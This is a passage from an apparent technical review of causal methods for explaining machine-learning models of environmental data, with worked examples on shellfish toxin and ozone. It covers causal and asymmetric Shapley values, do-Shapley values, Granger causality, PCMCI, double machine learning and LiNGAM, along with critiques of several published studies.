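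In more than 70 per cent of the catchments fed mainly by rain, a brief rise in temperature led the LSTM to predict more streamflow, even with no rainfall. Where snow dominates, the LSTM often used potential evapotranspiration as a proxy for snowmelt. Both rise in sunny spring weather, but higher potential evapotranspiration doesn't add meltwater to a river.

Bayati and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including seasonal confounding, missing inputs, and training one model on catchments that work in different ways. A SHAP analysis of such an LSTM could correctly show that warm days raise the predicted flow, and an analyst might then invent a physical reason for the effect. This evidence is probably the closest to the shellfish study, because the LSTMs were trained on real weather records and selected for good predictions.

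A general principle is a less exact reference than a simulator, though, because it usually gives the direction of an effect but not its size, and it can have exceptions. For example, some catchments fed mainly by rain also get a little snow, and a warm day there could increase streamflow by melting it. Each impulse also changed only one input, so potential evapotranspiration stayed the same when temperature rose. Warming reduces streamflow over a few days mainly through evaporation, so the correct response to temperature alone might be close to zero instead of negative. Neither point would easily explain an increase in 70 per cent of catchments.

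Observations can also provide a reference. *Assessing behavior and performance of deep learning models using dynamic fingerprints* (Kirchner, 2026) compares the behaviour of LSTMs with impulse responses estimated from real-world data. This comparison does not rely on a simulator's equations, but the estimates must account for confounding. If warm days and high flows share a cause, an estimate that ignores it could contain the same error as the LSTM.

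### Problems without a trusted simulator

A match with a simulator supports a claim about the environment only as far as the simulator is accurate. In the artificial coastal network, water that rises above a drain's rim disappears from the calculation, and a one-way flap stops the sea from flowing in. A town where floodwater collects in the streets, or where seawater comes up through the drains, could respond quite differently to the same storm, and a model that matched the simulator perfectly would then be wrong about the town. More paired runs will not reveal a process that the simulator omits.

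For many environmental outcomes, no simulator is good enough to serve as a reference. Engineers have equations for water in a pipe, but nobody can write a reliable equation for how tetrodotoxin levels respond to light, salinity or temperature while the toxin's source is unknown. If a simulator used a guessed equation, its results would reflect that guess.

A physical simulation of the estuary's currents could still show how opening a sluice changes salinity and temperature at each shellfish bed. Researchers could use paired runs to check whether a neural network had learned those effects. The simulation would not test whether those changes affect toxin levels, which requires evidence from the shellfish beds or from experiments.

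## Shapley values that use a causal graph

In the light and temperature simulation, the best model predicted the toxin from temperature alone, and marginal SHAP gave light a value of 0. That value correctly describes light's effect on the toxin if the season brings both bright days and warm water, but not if light warms the water and so affects the toxin through temperature. Both cases can produce identical records, so no attribution method can distinguish them without more information. Several methods let the analyst supply that information as a causal graph.

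### Letting one input affect another

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep Shapley's formula but use the payoff

$$v(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

where f is the model and $x_S$ stands for the actual values of the present inputs. Janzing and colleagues justified marginal SHAP with almost the same expression, but they meant setting the numbers that enter the program, which leaves the other inputs alone. Heskes and colleagues mean setting the real variables. If the graph has an arrow from light to temperature, setting light also changes the values that the software draws for an absent temperature input.

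Take the model f = T on the day when light (L) and temperature (T) are both 2. Suppose their correlation of 0.9 arises entirely because light warms the water. Setting light to 2 then raises the average temperature to 1.8. The payoff is 0 with no inputs present, 1.8 with light alone, and 2 with temperature alone or with both. Light adds 1.8 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after temperature, so its causal Shapley value is the average, 0.9. Temperature adds 2 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after light, so its value is 1.1.

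Now suppose the season causes both light and water temperature, and light doesn't warm the water. Shading the water would leave its temperature unchanged, so light alone has a payoff of 0. The causal Shapley values are then 0 for light and 2 for temperature.

Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution into a direct and an indirect part. If P is the set of inputs that joined before input i, and R is the set that will join after it, the two parts are

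$$\text{direct}=E\bigl[f(x_{P\cup i},X_R)\mid do(x_P)\bigr]-v(P)$$

$$\text{indirect}=v(P\cup i)-E\bigl[f(x_{P\cup i},X_R)\mid do(x_P)\bigr]$$

The direct part is the change in the average prediction when the model receives the new value of i but the later inputs keep their old distribution. The indirect part is the further change when those inputs respond to i. The model f = T does not use its light input, so light's 0.9 is entirely indirect, while temperature's 1.1 is entirely direct. Marginal SHAP values have no indirect part, because the software never adjusts one input in response to another.

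Setting light to 2 has an effect of 1.8, but light's causal Shapley value is only 0.9 because half of the orders fix the temperature before light joins, and light then has no effect. The payoff for light alone is the relevant quantity for predicting what shading the shellfish beds would do.

Heskes and colleagues tried their method on a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted just over 6,000 rentals on each of two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December. Both days were about 13 °C, which is cool for October and mild for December. Marginal SHAP explained the two predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also gave credit to the season, so the two explanations differed.

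Shapley values that use causal knowledge can be computed without a complete causal graph. One example puts the variables in ordered groups, with the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather. Within each group, the analyst only has to state whether the variables share a common cause or affect one another. The same approach could suit a sequence model, with each day's variables as one group and the groups in date order.

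Heskes and colleagues defend these explanations partly on psychological grounds. They argue that people explain an event by comparing it with what is normal, and that 13 °C is not equally normal in October and December. This is a reason to find the explanation natural, but not evidence that the season affects bike rentals. In the shellfish model, placing sunrise before the weather in the causal graph could raise sunrise's score in the same way, and that score would then reflect everything that changes with the time of year.

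### Restricting the order in which inputs join

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, change the averaging instead. Ordinary Shapley values give equal weight to every order in which the inputs could join. Asymmetric Shapley values use a weight w(π) for each order π:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\bigl[v(P_\pi\cup\{i\})-v(P_\pi)\bigr]$$

Here $P_\pi$ contains the inputs that come before i in the order $\pi$. Frye and colleagues favour root causes by giving zero weight to any order that places an effect before its known cause, and equal weight to all other orders. They use the conditional payoff.

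If light warms the water, light must be added before temperature, so light receives 1.8 and temperature receives the remaining 0.2. If an unrecorded season causes both, either input can be added first, so the method averages over both orders and gives the same result as conditional SHAP. The table shows the values for light and temperature, in that order, for the same model and data.

| Causal graph | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | Causal Shapley | Asymmetric Shapley |
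|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light warms the water | 0 and 2 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| Season causes both | 0 and 2 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0 and 2 | 0.9 and 1.1 |

Light's score ranges from 0 to 1.8, depending on the graph and the method. When the season causes both light and temperature, asymmetric Shapley values still credit light with an effect it doesn't have. Recording the season and placing it first in the ordering would give light a score of 0, because in this example light gives no further information about temperature once the season is known.

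Asymmetric values are convenient because they work with a partial causal order. But they can change substantially when the analyst adds an arrow that represents no effect. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is "yes". The inputs are independent, and each receives 1/4 when the prediction is 1. If the analyst declares that one input causes the other, the asymmetric values become 0 for the supposed cause and 1/2 for the supposed effect. The causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 because the inputs are still independent in the data.

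Time seems to give the inputs of a sequence model a natural order. Frye and colleagues trained a recurrent network to recognise epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 readings. When they added the readings only in time order when computing Shapley values, the values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 readings. Ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording.

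The early readings rank high because they come first and the later ones mostly repeat what they contain. Most seizures last at least 30 seconds, long enough to fill the whole recording, and Frye and colleagues point out that no part of it is systematically more informative than another. They confirmed that the later readings add little by training separate networks on longer and longer stretches of the recording. The networks' accuracy closely followed the running total of the asymmetric values.

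The same thing could happen with the shellfish model's 35 days of water temperature. Shapley values computed in time order would give most of the credit to the earliest days, even if the toxin responded only to the last week. This would make causal sense if early warmth kept the water warm later, but it would be misleading if the season warmed both the early and late days.

### Estimating the graph from data

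Few environmental scientists could draw a complete graph for a dozen variables with confidence. *Causal SHAP* proposes estimating it from the data in five steps:

1. The PC algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are independent given some of the others, then works out the direction of as many remaining links as it can.
2. A second algorithm, IDA, uses regression to estimate the strength of each arrow. Multiplying the strengths along a path and adding up the paths gives each input's total effect on the outcome.
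3. The software calculates payoffs as Heskes and colleagues do, filling in absent inputs according to the estimated graph.
4. It multiplies each input's result by that input's share of the total causal strength.
5. It rescales the results so that they add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction.

The fourth step can distort a correct answer because the calculation counts causal strength twice. Suppose an outcome equals 2A + B, where A and B are independent, both average 0, and both equal 1 in the case we want to explain. Ordinary SHAP gives 2 to A and 1 to B, which are also their true effects. A's share of the causal strength is 2/3 and B's is 1/3, so multiplying the SHAP values by these shares gives 4/3 and 1/3. After rescaling to the original total of 3, A receives 2.4 and B receives 0.6.

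The same step gives a score of zero to any input with no path to the outcome in the graph, however heavily the model relies on it. Zero may correctly describe the input's real-world effect on the outcome, but an engineer could not use the score to find out whether a model depends on a faulty sensor.

The method did well in a simulation where smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also lead people to drink more coffee, which has no effect on the risk. KernelSHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it 0. Causal SHAP's scores for smoking and stress were 5.35 and 0.26, close to the reference values of 5.22 and 0.25. In the simulation of cardiovascular risk mentioned earlier, its scores for diet and sleep had the right sign but were too small, at 0.24 and 2.24 compared with references of 0.55 and 3.64. The PC algorithm had recovered the graph in both simulations, and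 neither had a hidden cause, so these tests provide little evidence about what happens when the estimated graph is wrong.

On two medical datasets, the researchers added inputs to a model in order of importance and measured how well it predicted. Causal SHAP had the best AUC on both, with 0.8594 against 0.8589 for the runner-up on one and 0.6271 against 0.6263 on the other. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.02, far larger than either lead. The test also measures only prediction, so a proxy could score as well as a cause.

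In the light and temperature data, the PC algorithm would correctly remove the link between light and toxin, because the two are unrelated among days with the same temperature. It could not determine the direction of the link between light and temperature, because an arrow either way fits the data equally well. The method also assumes that there are no hidden variables, so it would not account for the possibility that season, which was not recorded, explains that link.

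### False arrows and the order of events

*Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis* (Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the graph is wrong. Its method looks for the cause of an unusually large forecast error by estimating a graph, fitting an equation for each variable, and using Shapley values to compare the disturbance in each variable with an ordinary random one.

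The test used four simulated variables and didn't estimate the graph. It added a disturbance to one variable and one, two or three false arrows to the true graph, then checked whether the method ranked the disturbed variable first as the cause of an unusual value in another variable. The method did so about 66 per cent of the time for a disturbance of 0.5, 85 per cent for 0.7 and 99 per cent for 0.9, and the number of false arrows made almost no difference.

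Yokoyama and colleagues say this suggests the method may tolerate errors in the graph, and that the reasons need more study. A fairly simple explanation is that they only added arrows, without creating loops, so every variable kept its true causes. When the software fits the equations to enough data, it can give the false causes a strength close to zero. They did not test missing arrows, reversed arrows or hidden common causes. In the light example, an unrecorded season would give a false arrow from light to temperature an apparent strength of 0.9, and more data would not reduce it. They also checked only whether the right variable came first, not whether the Shapley values were accurate.

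Their application to a real dam has a similar limitation. They examined the five largest errors of a model that forecasts inflow to the Taisetsu Dam in Hokkaido, Japan, an hour ahead. Their method pointed to soil water at two places upstream, which makes geographical sense. But a simple score of how unusual each input was, calculated without a graph, ranked the same two places first.

In time series, the order of events rules out some arrows. Yokoyama and colleagues allow arrows only from earlier to later times or between variables at the same time. Wednesday's water temperature can't have affected Monday's sunshine, so the time order settles the direction of a link between them that the PC algorithm might leave undecided.

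Time order doesn't show that an arrow runs from light to water temperature. Monday's sunshine may come before Wednesday's warm water because it heated the water, or because a spell of southerly wind brought clear skies first and warm air later. Both explanations have the same time order, so we still can't tell whether light should score 0.9 or 0. Recording the wind would help, but a lag can't replace missing measurements of a common cause.

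The dates in a dataset can also give the wrong order of events. The shellfish dataset reuses some monthly water readings on later days, so a chloride value listed for the 20th of the month may come from a sample taken on the 1st. An algorithm that uses the listed dates could draw an arrow from rain on the 10th to a chloride reading taken nine days earlier.

### From the prediction to the outcome

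Even a correct graph of the inputs doesn't correct errors in the model. Suppose the season causes both light and warm water, and light has no true effect on the outcome. If training has split the weight between the inputs, f = 0.5T + 0.5L, light's causal Shapley value is 1. If nobody measured temperature and the model is f = 0.9L, the value is 1.8. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, write that causal Shapley values ensure that credit reflects causal influence and not spurious correlation, but this is true only of the relations between inputs. The model can still learn a spurious correlation between an input and the outcome.

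Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, avoid this by replacing the prediction with the outcome itself. The payoff for their do-Shapley values is

$$v(S)=E\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

where Y is the toxin in the shellfish, for example, and not a model's estimate of it. If the season causes both light and warm water, the do-Shapley values are 0 and 2, whichever of the three models an analyst happened to train. Jung and colleagues prove that these are the only values that satisfy four conditions. The values must add up to the total effect. A variable with no effect on the outcome must receive zero, and two variables with the same causal influence must receive the same amount. The values for any group of variables, added together, must also approximate that group's joint effect as closely as a weighted least-squares criterion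 allows.

The breakfast and diabetes example shows how far causal Shapley values and do-Shapley values can differ. Martin and Haufe calculated causal Shapley values for a model that predicts diabetes from blood glucose and the carbohydrate in the patient's breakfast. A large breakfast still received a negative score, because the model uses it to correct the glucose reading. The do-Shapley values are zero for both inputs, because neither eating breakfast nor changing a glucose reading causes or cures diabetes.

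Those zeros are correct, but they wouldn't help a doctor who wants to know which measurement is informative. For that purpose, Martin and Haufe propose cc-Shapley values, which are calculated by intervening on the other variables but only observing the one being scored. Glucose then gets credit and breakfast gets none. The "cc" stands for "causal context", but a high cc-Shapley value does not mean that the variable is a cause.

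An effect on the prediction equals an effect on the outcome under conditions that we can write down. Let m(x) be the average outcome among cases with inputs x. If no unrecorded factor confounds the inputs with the outcome, and the outcome doesn't affect any input, then

$$E\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=E\bigl[m(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

If the model has learned m exactly, the right-hand side is the payoff for causal Shapley values. Causal Shapley and do-Shapley values then agree, provided that the graph of the inputs is also correct. Marginal SHAP also required that no input affect another. Using a graph removes that condition but not the others.

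Jung and colleagues show that even when there are hidden common causes, observational records are enough to calculate do-Shapley values if no variable is connected, through a chain of hidden common causes, to a variable that it directly affects. Suppose the season is unrecorded, affects both light and water temperature, and affects the toxin only through temperature. The condition then holds unless light warms the water. If it does, light and temperature are linked by both a direct effect and a hidden common cause, and the record isn't enough to tell how much of their correlation comes from each. The condition also fails if the season affects the toxin in another way, such as through the breeding cycle of the shellfish.

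Researchers can do this check before any calculation. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) shows that checking each variable individually is enough, which matters when a dataset has too many groups of variables to examine. The graph must come from another source, though. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) allows hidden common causes and unknown equations but still assumes a known graph.

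Using the right causal graph can make the ranking of causes much more accurate. Jung and colleagues simulated an outcome with three causes under three graphs and compared the estimated rankings with the true do-Shapley ranking. The rank correlations were 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 for their method, and −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52 for conditional Shapley values. The two negative correlations mean that the conditional ranking was closer to the reverse of the true order in those simulations.

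Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, ask for less causal knowledge and answer a narrower question. They switch one yes-or-no input on and off in the model, keep the others fixed, and average the change in the prediction over the dataset. They prove that this average is nonzero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the outcome, if four conditions hold:

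- The model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.
- The statistical dependences in the data match the true causal graph.
- There are no unrecorded variables.
- The outcome does not affect any of the inputs.

The analyst doesn't have to know how the inputs affect one another. With f = T, the test correctly shows that temperature is a direct cause and light is not, whether or not light warms the water. Because the result is the same either way, a manager can't use it to find out whether shading would help. An input that acts only through another input gets zero, as rain did when nutrients were in the model.

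When a direct cause is unrecorded, Cheng and colleagues count the test as successful if it picks out a recorded proxy for that cause. This is reasonable for judging whether a model makes sense, but chloride would pass the test if it were only a proxy for nutrient-rich fresh water from upstream, even though adding salt would not affect the outcome. The test can also produce false positives. If local rain dilutes the salt too, rain can seem to matter because, at a given chloride level, more local rain implies less inflow from upstream. They show that checking whether an input alone is related to the outcome can remove false positives of this kind, but not all kinds.

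### A conclusion put in by hand

A sceptic could say these methods return the causal conclusion the analyst put in. In the example, light gets a causal Shapley value of 0 because the analyst drew arrows from the season but none from light to temperature. Citing the 0 as evidence that light doesn't matter would be circular.

The usual defence of using a causal graph is that leaving it out does not remove the need for causal assumptions. Reading a marginal SHAP value as a causal effect requires assuming that no input affects another, but a bar chart of SHAP values does not show this assumption. With a graph, a hydrologist can point out that an arrow is missing or reversed, and the analyst can correct it and repeat the calculation.

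The analyst draws the arrow from light to temperature, but its strength of 0.9 is estimated from the data and could have been zero. Some parts of a graph can also be tested. If light affects the toxin only through temperature, light and toxin should be unrelated among samples taken at the same temperature, and monitoring records could show that they are related. No such test can tell the two graphs in the example apart, because they fit the same data.

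The defence is convincing where evidence from outside the dataset supports the arrows. Hydrologists have good reasons to draw an arrow from rain to soil moisture, and a Shapley value that uses this arrow combines their knowledge with the data. The defence is much weaker for tetrodotoxin, because the toxin's source is unknown and most of the arrows leading to it would be guesses. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal relationships would cancel the benefits of their method, and they ask users to have an expert verify each one.

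When experts disagree about the graph, analysts can calculate the values for each plausible version and report the range. In the example, the causal Shapley value ranges from 0 to 0.9 for light and from 1.1 to 2 for temperature. Both graphs support the claim that temperature affects the toxin, but only one supports the claim that light does.

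## Estimating the effect directly

A researcher who finds sunshine near the top of a SHAP ranking can hypothesize that the shellfish would contain less toxin if there were less sunlight. Recalculating the Shapley values cannot test this hypothesis, because monitoring records may fit several causal graphs equally well. Some statistical methods can estimate the effect of sunlight from existing records under stated assumptions, and an experiment can measure it by changing the light.

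### Granger causality

In the 1960s the economist Clive Granger proposed a test based on the order of events. *Causal Feedback Discovery using Convergence Cross Mapping on Sea Ice Data* (2025) gives the usual definition: one series Granger-causes another if its past values help to predict the other's future beyond what the other's own past already provides. To test sunshine (X) and toxin (Y), a researcher fits two regressions with lags of up to K days:

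$$Y_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_kY_{t-k}+e_t,\qquad Y_t=\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_kY_{t-k}+\sum_{k=1}^{K}b_kX_{t-k}+u_t$$

Sunshine Granger-causes the toxin if the second regression's errors are smaller than the first's by more than chance would explain. Both regressions include past toxin levels because toxin accumulates in shellfish, so last week's level helps predict this week's regardless of the weather.

Despite its name, this is a test of prediction. Sunrise time would probably pass it, because knowing that it is May and not October helps forecast the toxin even when last week's level is available. Weather can also produce a false result. If southerly winds bring clear skies first and warm air later, sunshine will help predict the toxin even if only warmth affects it. Adding water temperature to both regressions could correct the error, but only if someone measured it.

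In *Accurate and interpretable PM2.5 prediction based on GC-AE-RegLSTM*, Li, Yang and Qin combine a Granger test with an LSTM that forecasts fine-particle pollution. The test suits forecasting, since a useful input doesn't have to be a cause, but it doesn't estimate how much the pollution would change if someone changed the input.

### PCMCI

Granger regressions become unwieldy with many variables. With 15 variables and 35 daily lags, each regression would contain 525 past values. *One Thing Leads to Another* (2026), a tutorial on finding causes in time series, describes the same problem for the PC algorithm, which has to hold more variables fixed as the longest lag increases. Jakob Runge and colleagues developed PCMCI (Peter and Clark momentary conditional independence) in 2019 to keep the number of variables held fixed small.

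Suppose sunshine warms the water a day later, warm water raises the toxin a day after that, and each variable also depends on its own value the day before. *Causal Graph Fuzzy LLMs* (2025) sets out the two stages of PCMCI, which would work like this:

1. The algorithm lists every past value, up to a chosen longest lag, as a possible cause of today's toxin. It removes those unrelated to the toxin, ranks the rest by the strength of the relation, and tests them again while holding the strongest ones fixed. Sunshine from two days ago drops out, because it adds nothing once yesterday's water temperature is fixed. Yesterday's toxin and yesterday's temperature remain. The algorithm makes similar lists for temperature and sunshine.
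2. It then tests each pair of variables at each lag while holding fixed the likely causes of both.

In symbols, the second stage tests whether

$$X^i_{t-\tau}\perp X^j_t\;\Big|\;\hat P(X^j_t)\setminus\{X^i_{t-\tau}\},\;\hat P(X^i_{t-\tau})$$

where ⊥ means "is independent of", τ is the lag, and $\hat P$ is the list of likely causes from the first stage. If the two values are still related, the algorithm draws an arrow between them. Fixing the causes of the earlier value matters because environmental series change slowly. Two slowly drifting series can seem related for weeks by chance, and *Causal Discovery in Semi-Stationary Time Series* (2024) explains that the second stage removes false arrows of this kind.

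The arrows have a causal meaning only under several assumptions. *Causal pathway from AMOC to Southern Amazon rainforest indicates stabilising interaction* (2025) uses a related method to study the effect of Atlantic currents on the Amazon, and it lists most of the assumptions in the table. The last column applies them to the shellfish records.

| Assumption | Meaning | Possible problem in Zeeland |
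|---|---|---|
| No hidden common causes | The record includes every variable that affects two others | The inputs don't include upstream nutrients or the organism that makes the toxin |
| Stationarity | The causal relations stay the same throughout the record | Light might matter only in spring |
| Fine enough sampling | Measurements are frequent enough to separate a cause from its effect | Some water variables have one reading a month |
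| Faithfulness | Variables that seem independent have no causal link | Two opposite effects of sunshine could cancel |
| Long enough lags | The longest lag covers the real delay | A 35-day window would miss a two-month delay |

Later versions relax some of these assumptions. PCMCI+ can detect effects that occur within one time step, and LPCMCI allows for hidden common causes. *Causal Discovery in Semi-Stationary Time Series* deals with causal relations that change in a regular cycle, as they might with the seasons.

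*Causal Time Series Modeling of Supraglacial Lake Evolution in Greenland* (2025) uses another version to choose inputs for a model of meltwater lakes, and concludes that this choice "ensures" that the model relies on causal predictors. That claim is too strong, because the choice is only as reliable as the algorithm's assumptions. One candidate input was the sun's angle, which at a given place and hour depends only on the date. Sunlight melts ice, but the algorithm might also select the sun's angle as a proxy for anything else that follows the calendar.

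### Rising air and the ozone layer

*Causal inference for quantifying chemical–dynamical pathways controlling tropical middle stratospheric ozone variability* (Galytska, Hassler and colleagues, 2026) applied LPCMCI to a system that scientists already understand fairly well. When air in the tropical stratosphere rises faster, it brings up more nitrous oxide and leaves it less time to turn into nitrogen dioxide, which destroys ozone. Faster rising air should therefore lead to more ozone.

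The researchers used monthly data on these four variables from August 2004 to December 2021. They subtracted the usual seasonal cycle and any straight-line trend, because two series that share a trend can seem causally related when they aren't.

Before analysing the real data, they tested the algorithm on a simulation with known links. It missed several links when given 120 months of data. With 240 months it found most of them, but it couldn't determine the direction of the link between nitrous oxide and nitrogen dioxide. The real record has about 209 months, so a missing arrow is only weak evidence that one variable doesn't affect another. It would be even weaker evidence in the shellfish record, which has eight springs.

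In the observations, the algorithm found the expected chain from rising air to ozone, along with signs of a hidden common cause of the two. Estimating effects requires a direction for every arrow, so the researchers themselves drew the arrow between the two from rising air to ozone. When they applied the algorithm to output from an atmospheric simulator, it did not reliably detect the link from rising air to nitrous oxide, so they used the graph from the observations instead. They acknowledge that their final graph combines the algorithm's results with expert knowledge and earlier research.

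With the graph fixed, they estimated each arrow's strength by regression, multiplied the strengths along each path and added the products. In their simulation, a one-unit increase in rising air adds 0.4 units of nitrous oxide a month later. The next two arrows have strengths of −0.94 and −0.95, so the effect on ozone that month is 0.4 × (−0.94) × (−0.95) = 0.36. Each variable also keeps 0.3 of its value from one month to the next. Adding the paths through that persistence gives an effect of 0.43 after two months and 0.32 after three.

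In the real data, the total effect of rising air likewise peaked after two to three months. Most of it passed through nitrogen dioxide, and the direct effect was weak. A model that received all four variables could therefore give rising air a low marginal SHAP value, even though rising air starts the causal chain.

### Double machine learning

PCMCI searches for a whole graph. Double machine learning, which the economist Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues developed, estimates one effect after the researcher has chosen the confounders. Let Y be the outcome, D the suspected cause and X the confounders. One model predicts Y from X and another predicts D from X. The researcher subtracts both predictions from the actual values and relates the residuals (what remains) to each other:

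$$\tilde Y=Y-\hat\ell(X),\qquad \tilde D=D-\hat m(X),\qquad \hat\theta=\frac{\sum_i\tilde D_i\tilde Y_i}{\sum_i\tilde D_i^2}$$

The estimate $\hat\theta$ is how much the outcome changes for each unit change in D that the confounders don't explain. Each model predicts only data it wasn't trained on, because otherwise it could fit the noise and distort the residuals. With daily records, holding out whole years is safer because neighbouring days are so similar.

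In the simulation where light (L) and temperature (T) have a correlation of 0.9 and only temperature affects the toxin, the best prediction from temperature is T for the toxin and 0.9T for light. Subtracting these predictions leaves two residuals, the toxin's random noise and L − 0.9T. They are unrelated, so the estimated effect of light is zero.

In practice both models will be slightly wrong. Suppose the first predicts the toxin as 0.9T and the second predicts light as 0.8T. The estimate is then 0.05. If the researcher skipped the second model and related the toxin residual to light itself, the estimate would be 0.09. Halving each model's error cuts the two-model estimate to 0.013 but the one-model estimate only to 0.045. The bias of double machine learning depends on the product of the two errors, which makes it less vulnerable to the spillover between correlated inputs that Pichler and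 Hartig found.

Direct estimation is still limited by the information in the record. Temperature explains 81 per cent of the variation in light, leaving only 19 per cent for estimating light's effect. With 144 samples, the standard error would be about 0.19, compared with 0.08 if light varied independently of temperature.

The researcher must also choose the variables in X correctly. As with SHAP, leaving out temperature would make light appear to have an effect it doesn't have, while including it would hide any effect light has by warming the water.

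### Temperature, sunlight and ozone in China

*Causal-inference machine learning reveals the drivers of China's 2022 ozone rebound* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a related method to check a SHAP analysis. Average ground-level ozone in China rose from 101.8 micrograms per cubic metre in 2021 to 111.6 in 2022. The researchers trained a random forest for each monitoring station on data from 2019 to 2021. The predictions for 2022 had an average correlation of 0.85 with the measured ozone.

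They then calculated how much each input's average SHAP value changed between 2021 and 2022. The average rose by 3.96 micrograms for temperature, or 38.9 per cent of the ozone increase, and by 1.88 micrograms for solar radiation, or 18.5 per cent. These shares add up to the 57 per cent they attribute to the two variables.

For the causal step, the researchers fitted a causal forest at each station. Causal forests also work with residuals, but use decision trees to let the effect differ between kinds of cases. Higher temperature and stronger sunlight raised ozone at every station. The researchers compared these effects with the slopes the random forests had learned and found correlations between 0.21 and 0.73, depending on the variable. They conclude that the relations in the random forests are "causally grounded".

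This is better evidence than a SHAP ranking alone, and it agrees with well-established chemistry, since heat and sunlight speed up the reactions that form ozone. But the 57 per cent comes from SHAP values, and the causal forests didn't estimate it independently. They also used the same measured variables as the random forests, so an unmeasured confounder could distort both sets of results in the same way.

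The researchers also treated every other weather and pollution variable as a confounder when they estimated temperature's effect, although some of these variables are mediators. They note that heat makes plants release more of the compounds that form ozone. One of their control variables, formaldehyde, is a marker for those compounds, so holding it fixed removes part of temperature's effect. *Revisiting the impact of temperature on ground-level ozone* likewise finds that temperature acts partly through these compounds and through the depth of the air layer near the ground, which was another control variable.

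Sunlight is a more plausible confounder, because it both warms the air and drives the chemistry that forms ozone. *Revisiting the impact of temperature on ground-level ozone* finds that leaving out solar radiation and other weather variables exaggerates the estimated response of ozone to temperature.

### LiNGAM and the CADEPT framework

The PC algorithm often can't determine the direction of an arrow. LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can, because it uses the shape of the random variation as well as the correlations. Suppose light is either −1 or 1, other influences on water temperature are also −1 or 1, and temperature is the sum of the two. The best straight-line prediction of temperature from light is then equal to light, and the best straight-line prediction of light from temperature is half the temperature.

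| Light | Other influences | Temperature | Error when predicting temperature from light | Error when predicting light from temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Predicting temperature from light gives errors of −1 and 1 equally often, whether the light is low or high. Predicting light from temperature gives zero error at the extreme temperatures and large errors in the middle. The errors are independent of the input only in the correct direction, so LiNGAM draws the arrow from light to temperature. If light and the other influences followed normal (Gaussian) distributions, the errors would be independent in both directions and LiNGAM could not determine which was correct.

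*Causal Relationship between Potential Shift and Molecular Structure in Concentrated Electrolytes*, a chemistry paper that uses LiNGAM, lists the method's assumptions: the relations are linear, the random influences are independent and non-Gaussian, and no confounder is missing. The last assumption rules out the main alternative explanation in Zeeland, that an unrecorded seasonal factor affects both light and temperature. If such a factor existed, LiNGAM would still return an arrow between the two.

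Fu, Yang and colleagues combined SHAP with LiNGAM in CADEPT, a framework for studying regional air quality in China. LiNGAM estimates the direction of each effect, which SHAP doesn't do. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) discuss CADEPT in *Explainable Deep Learning for Research on the Synergistic Mechanisms of Multiple Pollutants* and point out that SHAP can't show, for example, whether nitrogen affects phosphorus in a river or the reverse.

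But air pollution fits LiNGAM's assumptions poorly. Traffic emits several pollutants at once, so it confounds the relations between them unless the data include emissions. The chemistry is also nonlinear, and Wang and colleagues found that temperature's effect on ozone differed substantially between temperature ranges. Agreement between SHAP and LiNGAM is weak evidence of causation, because the same missing variable could bias both.

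LiNGAM can get the direction of an effect wrong. In *Solving the puzzle of quality of life in cancer*, it drew an arrow from patients' diagnosis to their sex. The researchers recognised the mistake because a diagnosis can't change someone's sex. A reversed arrow between two pollutants, or between chlorophyll and a toxin, would be harder to spot.

### The Kimberley study

Agbehadji and Obagbuwa (2025), in *A hybrid long short-term memory with generalized additive model*, added a causal step to an LSTM that predicts air pollution in Kimberley, South Africa. To explain the model they used LIME instead of SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around a single case. They took the input that LIME ranked highest for each pollutant and tested for a causal relation between the two with a linear regression:

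$$Y=\mu+\gamma T+\sum_i\beta_iX_i+\epsilon$$

Here γ is the causal effect and X is the set of remaining inputs. LIME ranked nitrogen dioxide as the most important input for predicting sulphur dioxide, but the regression reverses the direction this suggests, treating sulphur dioxide as the cause (T) and nitrogen dioxide as the outcome (Y). The regression also assumes that the remaining inputs are all confounders, not mediators or colliders, and that no confounders are missing.

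The larger problem is that the data are synthetic. Kimberley had no suitable records, so the researchers generated 6,210 rows of random values within the ranges reported for another station. If they drew each variable separately, as their description suggests, the pollutants are unrelated to one another and there is no real sequence for the LSTM to learn.

The study's estimate of the effect of nitric oxide (NO) on NOx supports this reading. NOx is the sum of NO and nitrogen dioxide, so with nitrogen dioxide held fixed, one more unit of NO must add one unit of NOx. The estimate was 0.008. The regression may well be right about the synthetic data, but it provides no evidence about the air in Kimberley.

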